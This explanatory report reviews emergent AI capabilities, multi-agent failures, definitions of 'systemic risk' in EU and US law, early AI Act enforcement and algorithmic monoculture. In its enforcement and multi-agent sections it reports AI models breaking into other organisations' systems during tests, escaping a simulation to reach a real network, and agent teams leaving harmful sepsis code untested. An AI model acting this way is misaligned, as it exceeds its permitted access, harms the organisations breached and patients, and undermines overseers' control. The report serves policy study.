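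Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models also learned earlier on average. The ability appeared when a model learned which earlier words to draw on. When they copied these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the ability appeared, they recovered most of the ability. But their largest model had only 410 million parameters. Nobody can afford to train the same frontier model dozens of times, so it is not known how much the abilities it acquires depend on chance.

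Since then, much of the argument has shifted to the practical question of whether emergence can be forecast. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny language models and watched for an internal structure that a particular copying skill depends on. The structure typically formed 975 training steps, or about 15% of the training run, before the skill appeared. Without changing the forecasting rule, Howe then tested it on two new set-ups, and the skill appeared within the predicted window in 19 of 20 runs.

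Howe also tried to make the rule fail by inventing a language in which the same structure was useful for something else. The rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs in which the skill could not develop. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the skill in the model's behaviour, raised none. Such rules work only for abilities whose internal mechanism researchers already know, and planning a cyberattack is hardly one of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, finds that nearly all evidence for such early warnings comes from researchers who looked for the warning sign after they knew what had happened.

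The same review describes a more general method, in which researchers fine-tune small models on a task, measure how much sooner the ability appears, and use the result to forecast whether models with up to four times the compute will have it. Kolt and colleagues estimate that training compute grew by four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024, so at that rate the forecast reaches less than a year ahead. Loss is easier to predict, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work that extrapolates it over roughly a twentyfold increase in compute. However, a forecast of a model's loss does not show which abilities the model will have.

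### Harm that no part contains

The idea behind emergent harm is older than language models. In a 1962 paper that Kolt and colleagues quote, the economist Herbert Simon defined a complex system as "a large number of parts that interact in a non-simple way". He added that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction will find it hard to infer how the whole behaves. Simon meant that this inference is difficult in practice rather than impossible. A trial run or simulation may well reveal a harm that inspecting the parts would miss.

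Kolt and colleagues argue that AI and its surroundings have the usual features of complex systems. Growth is non-linear, so small changes can have large effects. Feedback loops form when a system's output changes the world from which it later learns. Failures can cascade from one network to another. Together these features create tail risk, the small chance of a very large loss. One of their examples is an AI system that controls the water supply for the data centres that AI systems run on.

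Their example of feedback is software that predicts house prices. Suppose, to simplify, that an estimate starts out too high by an amount e, and buyers and sellers partly believe it. The software then learns from the inflated sales, so that a share g of each round's error comes back as extra error in the next. Adding up all the rounds (for g below 1) gives:

Total error = e / (1 − g)

If half the error returns each time, the total error is twice the original. If 90% returns, the total is ten times the original, and if all of it returns, the total never stops growing. An inspector who examined only the software would find the original error and might reasonably call it minor.

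Kolt and colleagues recommend that governments be able to act early and on a large scale, that rules change as information comes in, and that officials sometimes intervene on incomplete evidence. For example, officials might tighten a safety standard when interim results suggest a dangerous ability, before the final results are in. They borrow this reasoning from pandemics, where the harm from delay grows exponentially while the burden of precautions grows only linearly. If a harm doubles every month, waiting six months makes it 64 times as large, whereas six months of unneeded safeguards are six times as burdensome as one month.

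This is a good argument when harm multiplies, but a regulator who acts early does not yet know whether it will. Kolt and colleagues suggest judging by how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, and leave the details of particular settings to later work. They also think human oversight may be too slow at this scale, so AI may have to help supervise AI. However, they list AI models that evaluate other models as a possible source of new feedback loops.

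### When firms rearrange themselves around a rule

A regulation is also part of the system it regulates. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that laws that sort AI systems into risk classes may move harm elsewhere instead of removing it. In his scenario, a regulator imposes strict duties on high-risk hiring systems, and a company responds by splitting its system into a preliminary filter, a recommendation tool and a human review, each of which falls below the threshold. Auditors check the pieces separately, but the discrimination arises from how the pieces combine.

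A hiring process can fall below a warning level for discrimination even when each of its stages stays above it. Suppose there are three stages, and at each one women pass at 90% of the rate for men. Each stage has an impact ratio of 0.9, above the traditional American warning level of 0.8, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. An auditor who compared the applicants with the people finally hired would find the problem, so the remedy is to audit the whole process rather than abandon risk classes.

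Paz proposes a more ambitious approach in which regulators map how a whole system behaves, simulate a rule's effect before adopting it, and keep revising it afterwards. His white paper contains no data, case studies or simulations. He says the pattern has been "repeatedly observed", but names no company or law that shows it. The low number of published audits under New York's hiring law is at best weak evidence for his claim, since it does not show that any employer split up a system to escape the law. The EU's AI Act also closes part of the gap, because systems that profile people do not qualify for its narrow-task exemption. A proper test would compare outcomes for applicants before and after such a rule took effect, at firms inside and outside its scope.

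### One agent against nine

Experiments on AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, provide better evidence that a whole can behave worse than its parts. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, one as manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the single agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

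The two goals in the instructions cannot both be met. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, when treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 have sepsis, but the budget covers treatment for only 14. Any program that stays within budget therefore misses at least half of the sepsis cases, and according to the instructions, a missed case is fatal.

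Claude Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models in the study. Its teams wrote programs that caught about 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the programs its single agents wrote, so they missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. Two other strong models lost about 35 points, and the two weakest lost 5 or less. On the task of recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview lost only 3 points, while the other four lost between 12 and 17. An operator could not have predicted a team's behaviour from its model's capability or from the same model's results on the other task.

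Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used another model to read the transcripts and found that teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice the harm to patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had noticed it. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most effective measure was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead, an agent with the power to change any part of the program.

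The team's design probably contributed. In the basic version, the programmers could not message one another and each had a narrow assignment, so an agent that ignored somebody else's fault was also following instructions. All five models came from Anthropic, and models from other developers may behave differently.

Those agents had a common task, whereas the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) worked for different people and needed the same limited resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the paper compared one coordinator that served everybody with teams in which each person had an agent. The table gives results for teams that could exchange messages.

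| Setting | Measure of success | Claude Opus 5: coordinator / team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Programmers share a queue before a software release | Value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Patients share a clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

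In the fourth setting, a group order or booking, the coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did. With the computing budget, a team running on the stronger model did about as well as a coordinator running on the weaker one, so the arrangement mattered roughly as much as the choice of model.

Some of this is unsurprising, because a coordinator sees every request at once. But missing information was only part of the problem. In clinic scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the team failed some urgent patients even though an agent had the information it needed. For 80% of those failures, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the facts, but nobody booked the appointment in time. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

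Communication did not always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could share patient notes but not send messages succeeded 81% of the time, compared with about 70% for agents that could do both. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day and to act on what other callers said, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95%, well above the coordinator's. The failure was easy to correct, but only after somebody had watched the agents work together.

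Agents can also hinder one another even when none makes an obvious mistake. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents read the same record and chose between two options. One of the four models tested made the same choice every time, and another almost always did. With a third model, giving each agent a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from 6 to 7.25, apparently because the agents then made different choices. Giving all nine the same number made that model's results worse.

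METR found that many OpenAI agents acted together outside the laboratory in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Testing before release, monitoring after it

To catch emergent abilities, testers need to score individual steps as well as final answers, and to test often enough during training that no ability has time to develop between forecasts. They should also be cautious about comparing models, because the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that one model's failure at a task is weak evidence about another model of the same size, even if both were trained on the same data.

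Some dangerous behaviour is too rare to appear in any test of reasonable length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research that extrapolates from the highest probabilities of a harmful answer in a small sample of requests to forecast the risk over as many as a thousand times more requests. A developer that publishes such a forecast gives whoever monitors the model after release a specific prediction to check.

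Emergent harm needs a different test, because a compute threshold cannot distinguish a single agent from the team that missed the sepsis cases. Nine copies of a model have the same training compute as one. Whoever assembles a team has to test it with the size and roles it will have in use. Such tests are expensive: running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with teams of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, and Paliskara and colleagues say that most researchers cannot yet afford such experiments. Monitoring after release should follow results for the whole group, such as the share of urgent patients seen in time, because each agent's record may look acceptable on its own.

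Often no developer or employer chooses which agents will work together, as when several people's assistants meet in one shared food order, so none could have tested the combination beforehand. The company that runs the ordering platform can still watch what happens and change its software. In *Worse Together*, agents often placed the group's order before reading their messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages, and 73% then met the request, compared with 46% when they reran the orders without the rule.

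## "Systemic risk" and what official documents count as AI risk

"Systemic risk" could naturally describe a fault that lies in a system as a whole rather than in any one part, as when nine agents together miss patients whom a single agent would have caught. The EU's AI Act uses the term much more narrowly, and two older bodies of law use it in two other ways.

### Banks, platforms and models

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads from one institution to others until the whole system stops working. The 2010 regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board defines it as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. Suppose a bank has €5 billion of its own capital and has lent €6 billion to a second bank. If the second bank collapses and repays nothing, the first is insolvent too, however carefully it chose its other loans.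 The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, therefore scores the largest banks on their size, links to other institutions, difficulty of replacement, complexity and cross-border business, all weighted equally, and not on how good they are at banking.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses "systemic risk" for the effects of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every year these companies must assess the risk that their services spread illegal content, damage fundamental rights, distort elections and public debate, or harm public health, children and people's well-being. A platform can pose a systemic risk in this sense without any chain of failures, even when it works as its engineers intended, because so many people use it. The assessment must therefore cover how users behave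 as well as how the software ranks posts.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it. The condition about capabilities comes from the scaling-based conception, while those about reach and spread would also fit in platform or banking law.

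| Body of law | What makes a risk systemic | A harm that counts | A harm that probably does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Trouble spreads between institutions and reaches the wider economy | One bank's collapse makes its lenders insolvent | A fraud ruins one bank's customers and goes no further |
| Digital Services Act | A service has so many users that its effects reach society | A huge platform's ranking software promotes illegal content | The same content circulates on a small forum |
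| AI Act | Capabilities at the frontier could cause harm on a large scale | A new model helps a novice make a pathogen | Thousands of employers rely on the same flawed but modest model |

How much the AI Act's definition excludes depends on how strictly one reads "specific to". A strict reading covers only risks that would not exist without frontier capabilities, while a loose reading also covers risks that those capabilities make considerably worse. Mass unemployment would fall outside the strict reading, since employers could replace many workers with models well behind the frontier, but it might fall within the loose one.

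Under the Act, the Commission also considers reach when deciding whether to add a model below the compute threshold to the systemic-risk category. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This helps determine which developers have duties, but it does not widen the definition of the risks they must look for.

The choice of law affects what counts as a systemic risk. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation of X over its AI tool Grok after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission used the DSA. X has enough users for the spread of such images to count as a systemic risk under that law. The images fit the AI Act's use of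 the term badly, because image models far behind the frontier can also produce them.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 3(65) is too general for developers to work out from it what to test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary, and developers that follow the code have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), while Meta is the best-known company that has not signed. Non-signatories can expect more requests for information.

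The Code's safety and security chapter names four "specified" systemic risks that every signatory with a model in this category must assess. They are loss of human control over a model, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All four resemble dangers that companies already tracked in their own safety policies.

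Developers must also look for other systemic risks. An appendix offers starting points, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power. To decide whether one of these risks is systemic, the developer applies the Act's three conditions and considers aggravating features, such as how fast the harm would spread, whether it is reversible, and whether it could set off further harms. Cascading failure, the core of systemic risk in finance, is one of several considerations here. Under the Code, developers also consider sources of risk besides capability, including a model's tendencies, its number of users and its interactions with other AI systems.

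The four specified risks still face stricter requirements. For each, the developer must define measurable tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and decide in advance which level of risk is unacceptable. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A developer that considers concentration of power and concludes that the risk is not specific to its model's capabilities does not have to do anything more about it. The developer is not a neutral judge of that question, and there is no agreed test for answering it.

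The Commission may expect more than this minimum. In its July 2026 press release, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, it lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four risks as large-scale harms that developers must address. But a press release adds no duties, and the first real indication of what the Commission expects has come from its questions to companies.

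### The first months of enforcement

Until August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could only ask developers to cooperate. Christoph describes three increasingly intrusive powers it has gained since. It can demand documents. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the EU market. A company that withholds information or access risks a fine of up to 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, which is lower than the fine for breaking the main duties. Rules on how the Commission runs evaluations and fine proceedings came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

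The European Commission still prefers informal talks with developers, which it calls "a first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for cases that talks do not settle. But it quickly began using the mildest of those powers, the formal request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

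OpenAI and Anthropic soon received closer attention because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has also asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, what the companies have changed since and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

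On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the investigations do open, the DSA's record suggests that penalties will not follow soon. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers over large platforms, but none of its early DSA cases led to a fine in the first year.

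The AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market could stop the cases altogether. The break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters of that exception had planned trials in mind. It is unclear whether the exception covers a model that gets into a real company's network from what was meant to be a simulation. If the Act does not apply, a law that ties systemic risk to frontier capabilities would have little power over the laboratories where those capabilities first appear.

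The Commission's questions also make it harder to describe the AI Act as a purely scaling-based law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. An organisation can do each of these well or badly. Capability determines which companies have to answer, but an official has to ask about network settings, contractors and logs to find out why a model reached the internet.

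Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

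### International lists that put society beside capability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses "systemic risk" in a fourth sense. It divides the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, which includes biological weapons and cyberattacks; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and systemic risks. The systemic risks are the effects of widespread use on jobs and on people's autonomy, meaning their ability to think and decide for themselves. This is nearly the reverse of European usage, in which the leading examples of systemic risk are weapons, hacking and loss of control.

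The report's list of systemic risks has also become shorter since the first edition, in 2025, which included market concentration and environmental damage. What counts as a systemic risk evidently depends on editorial choices each year as well as on what is dangerous.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, sorts risks into those inside the technology, those in its application and those that follow from its use, and does not use "systemic risk" as an organising heading. The third group includes disruption of employment and emotional dependence on human-like chatbots. The framework also warns of weapons knowledge reaching the wrong people and of AI escaping human control. Like the international report, it is guidance, so including a danger in it does not by itself create any duties.

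The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group of experts, gives a more practical list. One of the group's three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, also chairs the AI Act's Scientific Panel. The report defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed compute threshold, and divides its risks into five areas. According to the report, crime, false information and failures in critical systems already do considerable harm, effects on employment and education are building up gradually, and the conditions that might lead to a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

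The report then recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and long-term monitoring and early adjustment for slow ones. For harm that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before release, capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. The remedy for irreversible harm comes from the scaling-based conception and the remedy for slow harm from the socio-technical one, so a government could adopt the whole scheme without choosing between them. Few governments seem ready to do so, since fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the report assesses had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

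### What 684 American documents mention

Counting the risks mentioned in official documents comes closer to showing what a government worries about than an expert list of possible risks does. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed 684 federal documents on AI, dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. They recorded whether each document mentioned any of 24 risks, and whether it also described detailed measures, typically for a paragraph or more. The table shows ten of the risks.

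| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals of its own | 38 | 6% | 10 |
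| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 |

Security is the most common concern in this table, and it applies to spam filters as well as frontier models, so it is not specific to the scaling-based conception. More than twice as many documents mention AI that works too poorly as mention dangerous capabilities, which are central to that conception. But the documents that discuss dangerous capabilities are more likely to propose detailed measures (33%, against 22% for security).

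Coverage of socio-technical risks is good for governance failure and competitive dynamics, which concern institutions, but poor for job quality, concentrated power and groups of interacting agents. Hung and colleagues observe that gaps tend to occur where harm is indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible for it.

These counts are an imperfect measure of attention. The collection includes proposals as well as enacted law, so a bill that never passed counts as much as a major executive order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, coded the documents. The researchers chose it after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents. The published definition of fraud also appears to have been swapped with that of weapons and cyberattacks, so the counts for those two risks (160 and 112) are best set aside.

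The collection's most serious gap is that it mostly leaves out general laws that do not mention AI. A statute against hiring discrimination applies whether or not an employer uses software, but the collection does not count it. This omission affects the two conceptions differently. People who think harm comes from how organisations use technology will often want employment law, consumer law and bank supervision to deal with it, whereas people worried about a model that could help to build a weapon are more likely to need a new law that mentions AI.

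Finance illustrates the problem. Hung and colleagues compared the documents with a survey in which experts rated how vulnerable each industry is to each risk. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the industry's share of mentions:

Gap = (vulnerability rating − 1) / 4 − share of the documents on that risk that mention the industry

Experts gave finance a median rating of 5, the highest possible, for 17 of the 24 risks. One of these was fraud, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance. With the top rating counted as 1, the gap between rating and coverage is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. Closing it would require every document on fraud to mention finance, which nobody would want, and Hung and colleagues use the scores only to rank gaps. Finance has the largest gap of any industry but is also among the most heavily supervised. The ranking is therefore a reason to check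 whether banking rules cope with AI, but it isn't evidence that they fail to.

A document can also name a socio-technical danger without treating it in a socio-technical way. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports by official AI committees in 18 American states and found that the committees emphasised benefits over risks and discussed the risks briefly and in isolation. Such a report could look thorough in a count of mentions even if it listed bias, privacy and job loss as separate defects and never discussed how an agency's staff, budget and software would affect one another.

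### What experts fear, with and without safeguards

Hung and colleagues used a survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues. It covers the same 24 risks, so it gives some idea of how official attention compares with expert concern. The experts gave 18 of the risks a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no further precautions are taken. Their estimates stayed above 10% for five risks even if governments and companies make practical, affordable efforts to reduce them: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the concentration of power (11%).

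Two of these five risks fit the scaling-based conception well. The other three are social and economic, and federal documents rarely discuss them. Environmental harm appears in 38 documents, inequality and job quality in 36, and the concentration of power in 21. At most ten documents give detailed measures against any of the three. By this comparison, American policy neglects the social risks on the experts' list more than the technical ones.

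The experts' definition of catastrophe weakens the comparison, because it treats a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion in financial loss. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would equal a loss of over $10 trillion, more than a hundred times the financial threshold. A recession in one large country could cost $100 billion. An 11% chance of catastrophe from unemployment may therefore refer to a much smaller disaster than a 12% chance from weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match.

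The 18 figures also can't be combined into an overall forecast. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and they did not ask experts about the total. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated any one risk, and specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave far lower odds of catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, with deaths in the hundreds of millions.

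The effect of safeguards is also hard to interpret. When the experts assumed practical safeguards, their estimate fell from about 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics and from about 22% to 12% for dangerous capabilities. They may think these risks are easier to reduce than others, or the estimates may have fallen furthest because they started high. The experts may also have imagined different safeguards, since the survey described them in a single sentence.

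### Whether either conception dominates

Oldenburg and Papyshev's criticism that the 2023 executive order equated computing power with danger may be fair, but it does not apply to federal policy as a whole. Fewer than one document in five mentions dangerous capabilities. Most of the attention goes to making AI secure and reliable, as officials would want any other software to be. Officials can pursue those goals without a theory of scaling or of organisations.

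By contrast, anyone who looked only at recent AI laws could reasonably conclude that the scaling-based conception had won. The newest binding duties on developers, in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, follow that conception in whom they cover. The EU can already enforce its duties on the most capable models, while its high-risk rules are still on hold.

But most of the law that governs a bank's lending software or a hospital's diagnostic tool is older than these statutes and does not mention AI. It regulates lenders, employers and doctors according to how they affect people, which is roughly what the socio-technical conception recommends. It is uncertain how well this law works for AI, since Robodebt ran for years under ordinary administrative law. Still, a fair comparison has to include this law, and neither conception dominates once it is included.

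Some harms are covered by neither set of rules. If a thousand firms each lawfully replace a few workers, or AI agents from several companies interfere with one another, there may be no frontier model to test and no single employer or developer that has breached a duty. The EU's definition of systemic risk excludes most of these harms, although in finance the term is used for damage that no institution causes alone.

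## Cascading failures and reliance on the same models

A cascading failure is a failure in one part of a system that causes failures in other parts that depend on it. In an example from Kolt and colleagues, a power cut takes down internet connections, and the loss of those connections causes further power cuts.

When ten banks' computers fail on the same day, one failure may have caused the others in a cascade, or the faults may be unrelated. If the banks all went down because they run the same faulty software, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Spare cash and limits on lending between banks can stop trouble from spreading, but they help much less when every bank already has the fault. A common-cause failure can also start a cascade, since ten banks that stop making payments on the same morning will leave other firms unable to pay their own bills.

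### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who doubted that extra safeguards make complex systems safer, set out his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His theory uses two properties of systems, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot see or did not expect. Coupling is tight when there is no slack, so a problem in one part immediately affects the next. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, because everyone can see where it stopped. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department rarely stops the others. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow thought serious accidents there were normal, meaning that even careful staff could not rule them out.

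At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel led operators to think it had closed. Believing the reactor held too much water, they cut the flow of emergency cooling. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) summarise the general pattern as several trivial causes, each harmless alone, combining to produce a catastrophe.

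Maas (2018) argues in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many AI systems have both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Operators often cannot tell whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attacker, and systems that trade shares or defend networks act faster than a person can intervene. An automatic shut-off is one more part that can fail unnoticed, and people who trust it may take more risks. Maas allows for exceptions. When a court takes weeks to act on a risk score, somebody has time to catch a mistake, and hospitals or airlines have a common interest in sharing lessons about safety. Both protections are weak among rivals who gain from being fastest.

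Researchers at Berkeley objected to Perrow's pessimism. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which had few serious accidents despite complex operations and little slack. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior staff stop the work. According to the You On AI Encyclopedia's *Normal Accidents*, Perrow accepted this evidence but replied that such discipline is rare and expensive.

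High reliability may be rarer still with AI. High-reliability organisations learn from near misses, and Maas points out that nobody may know what a near miss looks like in an opaque system. Nor does anyone command all the firms in a market as a captain commands an aircraft carrier. But Perrow's theory is a poor guide to how often accidents will happen. Bianchi and colleagues describe them as nearly unavoidable if a system runs long enough, but the same is true of almost any event that could happen. A system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major accident each year has a 63% chance of at least one in a thousand years but only a 3% chance in thirty, so a regulator needs to know which period matters.

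### Ten banks and one model

Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors. Suppose ten banks each use a model to approve payments, and each model fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is:

0.01^10 = 10^(−20)

If all ten banks share one model, the chance is 1%. The table's middle column shows a less extreme case, in which the banks have separate models but a tenth of each bank's failures come from a fault that affects all ten at once.

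| | Separate models, independent failures | Separate models, a tenth of failures shared | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks with a failure per day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days with at least one failure | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Days on which all ten fail | 10^(−18)% | 0.1% | 1% |

The shared model fails on two or three working days a year, while with independent models at least one bank has trouble on about 24. A supervisor who wanted as few bad days as possible would therefore choose the shared model. But when the shared model fails, no bank is left to handle the others' payments. If damage grows with the square of the number of banks affected, the shared model causes about nine times as much expected damage as independent models would.

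The middle column is more worrying for policy because the banks bought ten different models, yet all ten fail together about once every four years. If the failures were independent, a joint failure would not happen in the lifetime of the universe.

Monoculture can also do harm without any breakdown. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that firms may each choose the more accurate tool and end up with worse results overall. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, two firms, in random order, each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. A manager using their own judgement ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. Software does slightly better, with 55%, 25% and 20%.

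If both firms use the software, the first hires its top choice and the second hires the next applicant on the same list, so one of them gets the good applicant 80% of the time (55% + 25%). If both rely on their managers, the first firm succeeds 50% of the time. When it fails, the second firm's manager independently assesses the two remaining applicants and picks the good one 65% of the time, for a total of 82.5%. Yet each firm does better with the software whatever the other does, so both will buy it.

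The loss here is only 2.5 percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on such losses in a modelled hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, though it leaves open whether this holds in other models. An average loss doesn't show who bears it. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues asked whether the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. In their tests, systems that shared training data rejected the same individuals more often. Sharing an underlying general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

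### How far language models share errors

The largest set of measurements comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, counting only the questions that both models got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

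Buying models from different developers does less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on about 2 percentage points more of their errors than other pairs, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13 points more. On Hugging Face the effects were closer, at about 7 points for sharing a developer and 5 for higher accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging despite surface differences.

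Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Many have one tempting wrong answer that people who answer incorrectly would probably choose too. When the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error, which happens most often with accurate models. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues more generally that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one thinks independence would look like and on which models and questions one includes.

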